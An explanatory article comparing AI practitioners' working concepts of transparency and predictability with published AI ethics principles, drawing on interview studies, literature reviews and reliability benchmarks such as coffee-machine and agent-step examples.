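# How AI practitioners' working concepts of ethics differ from academic AI ethics principles

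## What do AI ethics principles say, and how do researchers find out what practitioners mean?

AI ethics principles are short, general statements of how people ought to build and use artificial intelligence. Typical principles are that a system should be transparent, treat people fairly and do no harm, and that someone should be accountable for its effects. Governments, companies, universities and professional associations publish them in lists, called principle sets, most of which are voluntary.

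The engineers, product managers and other staff who make AI systems use many of the same words, though not always for the same things. For example, an ethicist who asks whether a system is transparent may want to know whether a person refused a loan could learn the reason, while a developer may think the question is about whether the team documents its code. Since 2019 researchers, many of them in software engineering and human-computer interaction, have studied this difference by interviewing and surveying practitioners and, much more rarely, by watching them work. Their findings depend a good deal on which list of principles they start from and how they ask their questions.

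### The main principle sets

In *Worldwide AI ethics*, Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023) collected 200 AI ethics guidelines from 37 countries and found that most of them (129) dated from 2017 to 2019. Four sets of principles are worth knowing first because studies of practitioners use or cite them.

The IEEE, an international association of electrical and electronics engineers, wrote its principles for people who design technology. The first edition of its *Ethically Aligned Design* lists eight general principles: human rights, well-being, data agency (people's control over their own data), effectiveness, transparency, accountability, awareness of misuse, and competence. Fairness is not one of the eight, although the summary states that "ethical" includes social fairness.

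In April 2019, a group of 52 experts appointed by the European Commission published guidelines for "trustworthy" AI. Its members came from technology companies, campaigning organisations and universities. According to *EU ethics guidelines published*, a notice from CSER, a research centre whose co-founder sat on the group, the guidelines contain seven requirements: human agency and oversight; safety and technical robustness; privacy and data handling; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; the well-being of society and the environment; and accountability. The group also wrote an assessment list that organisations can use to check themselves against each requirement.

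The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy states, adopted a recommendation on AI in 2019, and its principles likewise include fairness, transparency, safety and accountability. Australia's framework dates from April 2019 and contains eight principles. According to *Applying ethics to AI in the workplace*, the federal government and several states, including New South Wales, have since adopted it. Few other sets of principles separately list contestability, one of the eight, which means that people can challenge what a system decides about them.

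In *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) sorted the contents of 84 AI ethics documents into eleven themes to see how far the documents agreed. Five of the themes each appeared in more than half of the documents.

| Principle | Documents, out of 84 | Some of the terms that Jobin and colleagues counted under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, interpretability, communication, disclosure |
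| Justice and fairness | 68 | equality, non-discrimination, diversity, accessibility, redress |
| Non-maleficence (doing no harm) | 60 | safety, security, protection, precaution |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability, acting with integrity |
| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |

The other six ran from beneficence, or doing good, with 41 documents, down to solidarity with six. No principle appeared in all 84.

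This result, often cited as evidence of a worldwide consensus, shows one only in a loose sense, as the right-hand column of the table makes clear. A document that recommends publishing source code and a document that recommends a plain-language notice on a website both count toward the 73. Corrêa and colleagues compare Jobin's percentages with those of two other reviews. Much the same few terms appear near the top in all three, but their order changes with the sample and with how the researchers group related terms. Thilo Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) compared 22 guidelines and found accountability, privacy and justice each in 77% of them, and transparency in 68%. Jessica Fjeld and colleagues reviewed 36 documents and found fairness and non-discrimination in all of them, and privacy and accountability each in 97%.

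Jobin and colleagues found that the documents they reviewed agreed on the words but disagreed about what each principle means, why it matters, which issues and people it concerns, and how to carry it out. On transparency, the documents differed over what anyone should disclose, with proposals including source code, the use of data, the system's limitations and even investments in AI. Responsibility and accountability were "rarely defined", and the parties whom the documents made answerable ranged from individual developers to the whole industry. Documents also disagree about privacy. Corrêa and colleagues repeat an example from Fjeld's review, in which two documents that both count as endorsing privacy treat consent differently. A Chinese white paper of 2018 allowed for AI gathering more information about people than they had consented to give, while an Indian discussion paper called for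 mass public awareness so that people could consent effectively.

Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019), in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, could not tell whether the convergence among AI ethics principles reflected a deep consensus that many groups had reached independently, or a shallow one among groups that had read similar papers and built on each other's drafts. The researchers also argued that phrases such as "the benefit of humanity" are widely accepted because they commit nobody to much, and that terms like fairness can hide real moral and political disagreement among people who endorse them.

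There is no single academic definition of transparency or accountability, so any gap a study reports is between developers' understanding and the definition in a particular text. Many of the texts also come from outside academia. Private companies issued 19 of Jobin's 84 documents and government agencies 18, while academic and research institutions issued nine. Some of the practitioners in these studies work for firms that have published their own principles.

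### Practitioners and their working concepts

Researchers define "practitioner" differently. *Ethics in AI through the practitioner's view* (Pant, Hoda and colleagues, 2024), a review of 38 earlier studies, uses the word for AI developers, engineers, specialists and experts. This suits a software engineering journal but leaves out many people whose decisions shape a product. In its guidance for business, IEEE says more broadly that the duty to implement AI ethically "belongs to everybody who works with it". The wider sense is more useful here, so "practitioner" means anyone whose job is to design, build, manage, sell or govern AI systems in an organisation. This includes a procurement officer who chooses a hiring tool, who may decide whether the applicants it rejects can appeal even without ever reading its code.

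A practitioner's working concept of an ethical term is what that practitioner counts as satisfying it. Few practitioners have a definition ready, so researchers have to infer the concept from the questions practitioners ask and the steps they take. For example, the chief technology officer of a small Finnish company whose software makes suggestions to operators in paper plants told an interviewer that the operators do not know what happens inside the system and do not need to. The officer said they only need to understand that certain data goes in and that the suggestions are based on that data. Nobody in the exchange defined transparency, but the answer implies a standard for it that a developer could meet with an afternoon's training session. IEEE's standard, that the basis of a particular decision should always be discoverable, would take much more work to meet.

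### How researchers ask

The paper-plant example comes from *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2019), a small early study that illustrates well how this research is done. The team, at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland, interviewed six people at five companies. Two companies had fewer than 25 employees and made software for healthcare and for the process industry. The others were a general software firm with more than 400 employees, a consultancy with over 100,000 and a vehicle company with over 25,000. The interviewees included data scientists, heads of development, a functional designer and the technology officer already mentioned.

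The interviews were semi-structured, meaning that the interviewer prepares topics and questions but follows the conversation where it leads. The team mostly avoided the word "ethics", reasoning that people understand it so differently that their answers would be hard to compare. Instead, they asked about practice. To learn about transparency, for example, they asked how well the company documented its development process, and whether someone could trace a function or decision back to the person responsible for it. A data scientist can answer these questions without having read moral philosophy or guessing what an AI ethics researcher would like to hear.

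The team mostly avoided the word "ethics", but two questions used it. In answer to these, all the interviewees said that taking ethics into account was useful for their organisation and that its AI development practices did not do so. From those answers alone, the team would have concluded that the companies did nothing about ethics. When asked practical questions, however, the interviewees described documentation, audits, restrictions on where a system could operate and other measures that they had not thought of as ethics.

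To analyse the answers, the team borrowed a model of commitment from research on how software companies improve their working methods. The model separates concerns, which are things a person worries about, from actions, which are what they do about them. In the paper's example, a person who would like to lose weight but changes neither diet nor exercise has a concern but no commitment. For each topic, the team recorded who raised the concern, what drove it (such as a customer's wishes, regulation or professional pride) and what the interviewee or the company had done about it. If an interviewee described a concern but no action, the team entered "No recognized actions". The method suits the study of working concepts because it does not treat approval of a principle as evidence that the principle guides anybody's work.

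It is hard to turn a word like "accountability" into something researchers can ask about. The group explained its approach in a separate paper, *AI Ethics in Industry* (Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson, 2019), which broke accountability, responsibility and transparency into concrete activities and linked these to IEEE's numbered principles. Transparency covered tracing the system's features, predicting its behaviour, tracing decisions to individual developers and having clear ways of making decisions. Accountability covered preparing for unexpected events and misuse, handling errors, and data security. Responsibility covered, among other things, whom developers regard as responsible for harm and whether they feel concern about their software. The researchers set aside one scholarly definition of responsibility, a chain linking the system's actions to the decisions of everyone involved, because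 they could not turn it into something to look for.

When a developer describes an error log, researchers classify the answer under accountability, though the developer may think of it as ordinary good engineering. Matching practices to principles therefore depends partly on the researchers' judgment, and another team could do it differently. The researchers' choice of principles also affects what a study covers. The Jyväskylä group left fairness out of the five-company study, partly because it was missing from IEEE's list, so that study cannot be used to learn what its interviewees meant by fairness. Pant and colleagues took their definitions from Australia's principles, explaining that no universal set exists, and this choice brought contestability into their study.

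The researchers acknowledge that six people cannot represent an industry and that all of them worked in Finland, whereas much of the discussion of AI ethics at the time was American. The study also relies on the interviewees' reports of what actions were taken. The researchers did not inspect the documentation or sit in on the audits, and they note that they do not know whether the documentation was sufficient.

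Other methods make up for some of this. A survey puts the same questions to many people, which lets researchers count answers and compare groups. But researchers have to settle the wording in advance, and two respondents who both rate transparency as "very important" may mean different things by it. In a workshop, a small group of practitioners tries out a checklist or helps design a tool, and the researchers can see where they get stuck. Fieldwork takes the researcher into the workplace, sometimes for months. Contextual inquiry is a shorter version, in which the researcher watches people do their normal tasks and asks questions as they work.

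Observing practitioners can reveal things that interviews would miss. In 2020 Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed data scientists using interpretability tools, software that shows which inputs pushed a model towards its output. The data scientists relied too heavily on charts they did not fully understand, and used them to explain away suspicious behaviour by the model. If an interviewer had asked them whether they checked how their models worked, they would presumably have said yes.

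### How much evidence there is, and from whom

Deng, Balayn and colleagues published the fullest inventory of this research, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, in August 2026. It covers 161 peer-reviewed studies of "responsible AI", the usual industry name for work meant to make AI systems fair, safe, transparent and accountable. The team started with 45 papers they already knew, searched the main computer science databases and several others, and then followed citations in both directions until they found no new studies. Each study had to draw on industry practitioners, through interviews, surveys or another empirical method, and concern AI rather than software in general. The team excluded studies only of public-sector developers or academic researchers. The search, which closed in August 2025, found two papers from 2019, the earliest year, and 49 from 2024.

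All nine reviewers have published studies that met their own criteria, and five work at Microsoft Research. This experience helps them recognize what the papers contain, but they may have less distance from the field's habits than an outsider would.

Of the 161 papers, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops; 18 of the workshop papers also included interviews. Three used contextual inquiry, and two ran controlled experiments, in which researchers vary one condition and compare the results. Nearly everything known about practitioners' working concepts therefore comes from what practitioners have told researchers. Such evidence is good for finding out how people understand a term and what they think makes it hard to act on. It is much weaker for finding out how often they act on it, and with only two experiments, it can seldom show that a checklist, training course or rule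 caused anyone to behave differently.

Most of the participants are Western, but the size of the skew is uncertain because the review gives two figures for the American share without reconciling them. In their overview, Deng and colleagues report that 130 of the 161 papers, about 80%, included participants from the United States. Later they put the American share at 38.42% and the British share at 14.21%. These lower figures appear to be a mistake. The overview also records 73 papers with American authors and a share for British authors that works out at 27 papers, and dividing 73 and 27 by 190 gives exactly 38.42% and 14.21%. If so, those percentages describe where the researchers work, and only the 80% figure describes participants. That figure may also be unreliable, since other statistics in the overview have problems. For example, the interview studies are reported to have had between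 12 and 55 participants with a standard deviation of 25.79, which is more than that range permits. The skew is still evident without an exact figure, since only nine papers included anyone from Asia, and many researchers who reported gender and race noted that they had too many white, Western and male participants.

Participation is also voluntary, and people who agree to talk to a researcher about responsible AI probably take more interest in it than colleagues who decline, or have employers who are more relaxed about such conversations. Deng and colleagues list recruitment methods among the limitations their synthesis inherits from the underlying studies, but they do not estimate the effect. The likeliest bias is towards people who have already thought about these terms, because a developer who has never connected fairness with the job is hard to recruit for an interview about it. Machine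 learning engineers, responsible AI specialists and user-experience researchers also appear often in the studies, while lawyers, executives, compliance officers and procurement staff appear much less.

The largest gap in the research concerns generative AI, the systems that produce text, images or code. Most of the 161 studies deal with older predictive systems, which sort cases or estimate a risk, and the exceptions are mainly from 2025. A team building a credit-scoring model can list the decisions the model makes and the groups it affects, which a team building a general-purpose chatbot cannot do. Deng and colleagues consider it unclear whether findings about documentation, accountability or expertise carry over to generative AI. They call for studies inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where the pace and the stakes may lead teams to work differently than at established technology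 companies.

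## What do practitioners mean by transparency?

Academic writers on AI ethics generally call a system transparent if people can inspect how it works and find out why it produced a given output. Developers use the word more narrowly. Some mean that they themselves understand the model, some that users know roughly what goes in and comes out, and some that the team records who changed what. Much of the difference is about who should be able to understand the system, which academic definitions often don't specify.

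### The academic definitions

The Jyväskylä researchers took their definition of transparency from *Responsible Autonomy* (2017), by the computer scientist Virginia Dignum. She wrote that explaining a system's actions requires transparency about its algorithms and data, including where they came from and how they change. She concluded that developers should design algorithms whose workings people can inspect. A later definition of Dignum's, which *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) quotes, also requires that people be able to reproduce the mechanisms by which a system decides and learns, and it covers the governance of the data. Neither definition specifies who should do the inspecting.

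In *The ethics of information transparency*, the philosophers Turilli and Floridi (2009) call transparency a "pro-ethical condition" rather than an ethical principle, because it matters ethically only when other principles depend on it. For example, nobody can hold a company to account, or give informed consent, without information about what the company does. Disclosure can also be ethically neutral, as when a computer displays a notice that new email has arrived, and it can harm those principles if the information is false, partial or excessive. Turilli and Floridi want organisations to disclose how they produced their information as well, since a reader of financial statements cannot judge the figures without knowing how someone collected and interpreted them. A credit score presented without that explanation is equally hard to judge.

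Turilli and Floridi point out that computer scientists often use "transparent" in nearly the opposite sense from ethicists. In computing, a process is "transparent to the user" if the user never notices it, so an engineer and an ethicist can both ask for a transparent system and want different things.

In *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022) define something as transparent to an audience, for a purpose, when that audience can get relevant and understandable information about it that is sufficient for the purpose. A system can then be transparent to engineers who are looking for faults and opaque to the people it affects. The paper also distinguishes three causes of opacity: companies keep algorithms secret, most people lack the technical knowledge to follow them, and some models are too complex even for experts. Publishing the source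 code removes the secrecy, but most people still would not understand the algorithm.

Explainability is narrower than transparency. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) uses the term for attempts to give insight into a model's behaviour, whereas transparency also includes documenting the training, analysing the data and releasing code. A "local" explanation covers a single output, such as the refusal of one loan, and a "global" explanation covers the whole model. IEEE's principle that the basis of a particular decision should always be discoverable in effect calls for local explanations. Vakkuri and colleagues read IEEE's document as also encouraging companies to give users technical details of their systems, which developers have better grounds to resist.

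### Three working senses

Vakkuri and colleagues asked separately about transparency to developers, transparency to users and transparency of the development process.

All five companies wanted their developers to understand the system, and three had clearly acted on this. The healthcare company had studied its training data. The company that made software for paper plants had studied the AI it used as a template and built analytics into its own system. The vehicle company had examined its training and test data and verified its model, but its head of AI development said the neural network's complexity made it difficult to explain directly why the system had made a particular decision. The consultancy was still only planning its documentation, and the general software company had taken no action that the researchers recognised.

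The interviewees set a less technical standard for transparency to users. Four of the five companies had taken some step towards it, usually by educating customers or, at the consultancy, by writing helpful descriptions of the system. They wanted users to understand the basics. The consultancy's designer also wanted users to know that the information was uncertain, so that they would not expect it to be perfect, but did not know how much of a problem this was and had not really spoken to the end users. The developers did not object to letting users look inside the system, but they saw little reason to do so. The researchers concluded that developers think users lack the technical knowledge to gain anything from the details, but the interviews contain no evidence from users to support that belief.

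The companies agreed most about the development record. Three relied on documentation, mainly of code, to show who had changed what, when and why. Two of those also carried out audits, and the vehicle company had introduced a new management process. Customers and regulators were often the reason for these practices. The paper-plant company is not listed as using any of them, although the researchers later write that all five companies acknowledged the importance of documentation.

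Software teams kept such records long before anyone published AI principles, so a company can satisfy part of a principle without having read it. But Dignum's definition requires provenance, and a log of code changes may show who altered a line without showing where the training data came from or why the team chose it. According to Deng and colleagues, studies from before 2023 often found that data documentation was piecemeal and had little connection to goals such as transparency. More recent studies describe it as standard work that some companies include in staff performance targets.

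A second set of interviews by the Jyväskylä group suggests that a formal transparency requirement affects how well teams understand the algorithms they use. For *Implementing Ethics in AI*, Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson (2019) interviewed eight people working on three healthcare prototypes. One project, a statistical tool for detecting social marginalisation, was formally required to have transparent algorithms and data, and its team used algorithms that it understood in depth. The other two, a speech-based diagnostic tool and an indoor navigation aid, had no such requirement, and their teams used third-party components largely as black boxes. A developer on the diagnostic tool said that ethics-related technical material was "not relevant to the users". Yet the tool could affect whether someone received a diagnosis of memory illness, and patients might take its test unsupervised. With only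 three projects, the effect of the requirement is hard to separate from other differences, since the team that had it was also the strongest in mathematics.

### Who receives explanations

Bhatt and colleagues looked at the same question on a larger scale, interviewing about 50 people from some 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. The other 30 or so described how their organisations used them. Most of those organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most.

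Even there, explanations mainly went to machine learning engineers, who used them to debug models and check them before release. The researchers list eight deployed uses, of which five served engineers, three served loan officers, risk analysts or content moderators, and none served the people being assessed.

The most common kind of explanation scores each input by its importance to the output, often with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its players. In this case the winnings are the model's prediction and the players are its inputs. An input's share is the average change in the prediction when that input is added to different combinations of the others. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion combinations, so practical tools estimate the shares. One organisation used the method for lenders' credit models. Risk analysts checked that the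 model relied on the factors a person would, and the lenders' support staff could use the scores to answer customers. The organisation hoped to show explanations directly to end users eventually, but had not started doing so.

Technical problems, as well as indifference, can prevent transparency. In one insurance project, the organisation wanted to tell drivers which past drivers had most influenced the price they were offered. The calculation was too slow, and when it did run, it tended to pick out the same highly unusual drivers for everyone, which would have explained nothing to an ordinary customer. Some data scientists without explanation tools also wanted to explain decisions to people outside their companies. One company wanted to "show your work" to customers for underwriting decisions, and another needed explanations to answer complaints. These practitioners had a broader concept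 of transparency than their companies' practice would suggest.

Many practitioners also distrust the tools. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) drew on 42 interviews, and only one practitioner reported using explanation techniques to make a live product more trustworthy. Others said the explanations did not always make sense, or people without machine learning knowledge could not interpret them. One, whose application faced regulatory constraints, preferred a model simple enough to understand without such tools.

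### Explanations for clients and regulators

Regulators and paying clients have more power than most users to insist on explanations. For *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 practitioners at 11 companies, nine of them German. Definitions of explainability varied with the practitioner's job and the intended audience. One data scientist wanted to justify decisions to users and debug the system, while a solution architect in the car industry defined explainability partly as avoiding bias against people. Four of the 14 said explainability was a legal or regulatory requirement in their current work. Others described working out with each client what would count as an explanation, then supplying plots, "what if" examples or a custom dashboard.

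The practitioners were much less sure what explanations to give end users. Seven gave definitions aimed at these users, but five of them had no standard practice for providing such explanations. Ten of the 14 said they had trouble communicating with non-technical people. One suggested that understandable measures of performance and robustness would serve users better than an account of the algorithm. The interviewers had shown everyone slides about explainability just beforehand, so the answers may be more considered than what the practitioners would say unprompted at work.

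Outside pressure seems to be changing practice. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners mostly improvised their explainability work before 2022, and that many studies since 2023 describe explicit goals, internal audits and staff assigned to design explanations. However, motives seem to differ by workplace. *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, reports a survey in which 34 researchers and practitioners described a recent project. Twenty wanted to understand patterns in data, 20 to increase trust and 18 to debug a model. Only three mentioned complying with regulations. Since the survey included researchers, it may understate how much the law matters to companies.

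In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed industry practitioners and academics who work on language systems. They found that satisfaction with current explanation methods remains low despite increased attention to explainability, and that clearer definitions are needed.

### Do users gain anything?

The belief that Vakkuri and colleagues recorded in 2019 is still common in some industries. For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine news organisations, including the BBC and *Der Spiegel*, about the software that recommends articles. No organisation explicitly reported using explainability algorithms, although one interviewee thought the engineers "probably use everything" when debugging. Three organisations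 had dashboards that let editors see what the recommender was doing. Editors at one of them had objected when the recommender paired a report of arson attacks at a synagogue with an article about Holocaust Memorial Day.

Readers could therefore see very little, although editors could see a good deal. An engineer said that only one person, a student, had contacted the team about the recommender in its first year. A data scientist thought that explanations would benefit only a small group of readers and would not set the company apart from its competitors. Someone on a product team objected that explanations might provoke complaints ("don't poke the bear"). This objection concerns the organisation's comfort, and would apply even if readers found explanations very useful. The lack of enquiries is weak evidence that readers do not want explanations, because readers who do not know that software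 chose an article have no reason to ask how. Some of the nine organisations were open to explaining more, and one was considering a section headed "because you read".

Other studies suggest that people want explanations when they have a decision to make. *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022) reports interviews with 26 people in healthcare and policy, 14 of them doctors who also did research. According to Habiba and colleagues' summary, the interviewees wanted to question a model in ordinary language, as they might ask a colleague to justify a decision. All 26 already used explanation tools regularly, so they are not typical users, but they are a clear exception to the idea that users don't find explanations useful.

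*AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues, 2021) reports on interviews with 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Most took transparency to mean explaining a system's outputs. Some also connected it with open science, where the audience is other researchers who want to reproduce a result. One interviewee recalled a first meeting with the stakeholders of a medical project, who wanted to see the risk profile behind each score and did not ask how accurate the algorithm was.

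The best argument for the developers' view also comes from that study. One interviewee said that people need explanations only until they know how risky a system is, and can do without them once it works most of the time. Another compared this to air travel, where passengers rely on aircraft without understanding them. But passengers can do so because engineers and regulators inspect the aircraft for them, and because the passengers do not have to fly it themselves.

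### The paper-plant system

The software that makes suggestions to paper-plant operators is a good test of these different senses of transparency, because the operators have to act on its suggestions. The company would have to provide different things depending on which sense it adopts.

| What transparency means | What the makers would have to provide | What the company reported |
|---|---|---|
| Developers understand the model | Tools that show an engineer which data led to a suggestion, and how | Studied the AI it used as a template; built in analytics |
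| Users grasp it roughly | A short training session on what goes in and comes out | Educated its users |
| The team can trace development | A dated record of changes to the model, data and settings, with names and reasons | No action listed |
| IEEE's principle, including technical detail for users | A way to discover the basis of any one suggestion, and technical information about the system | Saw no need for operators to know what happens inside |

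Suppose the system suggests running the dryers hotter, and the operator suspects that this is wrong. The training session doesn't help, because the operator already knows that the suggestion came from the data. The company's technology officer has a point that a technical description of the model would not help much either. It would help if the screen showed that the suggestion depends mainly on one moisture sensor. An operator who knows that the sensor has been faulty since Tuesday could then ignore the suggestion without knowing anything about machine learning. The developers don't work in the plant, so they would have no way of knowing about the fault.

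Another option is a counterfactual explanation, which identifies the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the output. It might tell the operator that the system would have left the dryers alone if the moisture reading had been slightly lower. Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations were interested in these explanations because end users find them easy to understand, though the method can suggest changes that are impossible in practice.

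A development record would be of little use that night, but it would help the following week if the plant's managers noticed that the suggestions had got worse after an update and wanted to know what had changed. To meet Dignum's definition, the record would also have to cover the origin of the data and of the AI that the company used as a template.

Such a small company has reasons to hesitate before building explanation tools. They take time to build and can mislead, and an operator who trusts a plausible but wrong explanation may be worse off than one who has none. Testing the system thoroughly in one plant before selling it to others might prevent more bad suggestions than any explanation would. But the technology officer also mentioned keeping a human in the loop as one of the ways the company made sure its product worked. An operator who knows only that data goes in and suggestions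 come out can draw on experience, but cannot tell what a particular suggestion got wrong.

The narrower senses of transparency benefit users indirectly. Developers who understand their model can fix more of its faults, and they need that understanding to explain it to anyone else. Operators also have some protection that other people lack, because they work with the system every day and can see how its suggestions turn out and refuse to follow them. A loan applicant does not use the lender's software. The lender can be transparent in all three of the developers' senses, by training its loan officers, documenting its code and debugging its model, while a rejected applicant still does not know why they were refused.

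## What do practitioners mean by predictability?

A system is predictable if it does what its makers expect every time a given situation comes up. Developers worry about this a good deal, but it gets little attention as a separate topic in AI ethics. IEEE's guidelines discuss it briefly as part of transparency, and it is not one of Jobin and colleagues' eleven themes. Deng and colleagues do not list it among the topics their review set out to cover, although they do list accessibility and safety.

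By contrast, all six people in the five-company study by Vakkuri and colleagues were concerned about unpredictable behaviour. The interviewers had made predictability one of their topics, so this agreement alone proves little. The stronger evidence is that all six could name something they had done about it, while not all of them could for transparency.

### Preventing mistakes and reacting to them

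The interviewees described how they tried to prevent unpredictable behaviour and what they would do if the system made a mistake in use.

| Interviewee | To prevent unpredictable behaviour | If the system makes a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientist, software firm | Decide which errors are acceptable; prepare for incidents | Accept the small chance of error; react; apologise |
| Senior data scientist, same firm | Use representative training data; train the designer | React; apologise; communication plan intended |
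| Development lead, healthcare company | Cut functions; narrow the use of machine learning | Tell product developers; add the mistake to the training data; accept the small chance of error |
| Technology officer, paper-plant company | Accept the small chance of error; look for root causes | Pilot before full release; act on feedback; narrow functions |
| Designer, consultancy | Run the system only in confined spaces | Oversee pilots; cut functions; fix bugs when noticed |
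| Head of AI development, vehicle company | Validate the model | Keep backup systems |

The healthcare company's development lead said that removing functions had reduced the number of unexplained results, and that the company had so far explained every faulty one. This suggests a standard that permits errors as long as the team can find their causes. Three of the six interviewees accepted a small chance of error, and two of them pointed out that statistical tools make mistakes too.

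The two data scientists at the software firm had no plan for mistakes beyond reacting and apologising, although one intended to prepare something better. The researchers took this as a sign of weak commitment. An apology may be enough when a sales forecast is wrong, but not when a vehicle fails to brake.

The researchers found no clear driver behind the preventive work of four of the six interviewees. In five cases, they did find drivers behind the response to a mistake, such as customers' needs, money or the law. Prevention may have been ordinary engineering, which nobody outside the team had to demand.

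Four interviewees also counted cyberattacks as unpredictable behaviour, even though an attack comes from outside the system. This makes sense if predictability concerns what a system does, whatever the cause. If an autonomous bus leaves its route, the passengers are in danger whether the cause is a faulty model or a hijacker. The remedy can also be the same, and the vehicle company listed backup systems for both. IEEE, however, treats awareness of misuse as a separate principle. The interviewees described few security measures of their own, probably because their companies already had policies and departments for security.

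### Eight cups out of ten

Vakkuri and colleagues give the example of an autonomous coffee machine that succeeds 8 times out of 10, which leaves people wondering what happened the other two times. If each attempt is independent, the chance of five good cups in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so someone who drinks one cup each working day would get at least one bad cup in about two weeks out of three.

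The failures may not be independent, however. Suppose the machine offers ten drinks and always fails at the same two. It still makes 80% of the menu correctly, but anyone who orders one of the other eight drinks five times gets five good cups.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure of consistency that distinguishes these two machines. It calculates (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the success rate over repeated runs, and averages the results. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0. The first coffee machine scores 0.36 and the second scores 1. Because constant failure scores as high as constant success, the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

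The same researchers use "predictability" only for a system's ability to recognise when it is likely to fail. By that definition, the second machine would become predictable if it displayed a warning whenever someone ordered a drink it could not make. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running every task five times. Accuracy improved much more than reliability. Newer models' stated confidence matched their success rates more closely, but their results still varied from run to run.

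More recent models do better, but they still fail some questions when tested repeatedly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 times in all.

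If the tries were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Averaged over all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and half from questions it got right on only some tries. The top model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was correct on 97.8% of single tries and answered 97.5% of questions correctly on all four tries. Nearly all of its errors were therefore repeatable, so a tester who reran a question would usually see the same answer, right or wrong. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) draws the same distinction for exam marking, where a model can give a paper the same wrong mark each time it regrades it.

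Rewording a question can change a model's results more than repeating it does. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed one variant, but all 18 together failed the other three variants only 11 times in 324 attempts. A developer who had tested only one of those three would have had little reason to expect failures on the fourth.

These percentages do not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that earlier models had gotten wrong. Individual human testers also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but the researchers did not test how consistently people answered the variants.

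### Testing a system whose answers vary

A conventional software test supplies a fixed input and checks for an expected output. This works poorly for a language model, which can give different answers to the same request. One participant in *Testing the Untestable?* (2025) found that this variation "made automated testing a bit unreliable", and another said unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately, were not effective for features built on language models.

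Product teams have therefore had to decide what counts as good enough. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews conducted between February and May 2025 with 19 people who build or evaluate products that use language models. Twelve began with "vibe checks", trying the system informally and judging whether the answers seemed right. One of them, building a creative writing assistant, ran the same kind of prompt for different characters and scored each answer out of ten in a spreadsheet, but still described the result as "based on vibes".

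Another interviewee mentioned outputs that worked "two times in five". If tries are independent, a system with that success rate has a 92% chance of working at least once in five demonstrations, but only a 1% chance of working in all five. So a team can easily see that the system is capable of a task long before customers could depend on it.

Teams that built older predictive models could set a pass mark and keep it from one version to the next. The interviewees more often had to negotiate one for each project. At a company that makes case management software, the designers, product managers and engineers found they were all talking about different things. They settled on "groundedness", or whether the customer's documents support an answer, partly because people objected to it least. Nobody answered when the interviewee asked whether a bad score would lead the company to withdraw the product.

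The stakes affect how much variation a team will tolerate. An engineer working on a healthcare speech system said one wrong word could negate the rest of a clinical report, whereas a surprising line in a story may be welcome. Makers and users can also disagree about whether behavior the makers didn't expect is a failure. A researcher who worked on a voice interface for cars described test sessions in which the model did something only roughly related to the request. The technical staff called it a bug, but the user was delighted and thought the system had done exactly what they wanted.

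Teams that build agents (systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks) often restrict them to make them more predictable. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners responsible for 86 agents in use or on trial. They found that reliability was the main development challenge. They defined reliability as the probability of operating without failure for a specified period in a specified environment, an engineering definition that IEEE published in 1990, nearly three decades before its AI principles.

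That definition helps explain what the teams did, since they could improve reliability by narrowing the environment as well as by improving the model. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, an agent that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete ten steps without an error 74% of the time, but fifty steps only 22% of the time. Some teams let the agent read data but not change anything, or tested its changes in an isolated copy of the system first. Others released it only to their own employees, who could spot mistakes.

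These measures closely resemble the ones from 2019, when teams cut functions and used confined spaces. Teams again mixed up security with predictability, telling the researchers that restricting the agent also took care of security. One team kept using older models because newer ones broke its workflow. It valued familiar behaviour over possibly better average performance.

Both studies recruited participants largely through professional networks and events. They also date from 2025, so teams may have since loosened some of these limits as models have improved.

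### Reliable but harmful

Many sets of principles cover predictability under reliability, robustness or safety. Australia's framework has a principle called "Reliability and Safety". In the summary that Sanderson and colleagues gave their interviewees at CSIRO, this principle means that systems should operate reliably, for their intended purpose, throughout their lifecycle. The summary does not mention harm. The principle came up in 19 of the 21 interviews, more than any of the other seven principles, though reading the list beforehand may have prompted some interviewees to mention it.

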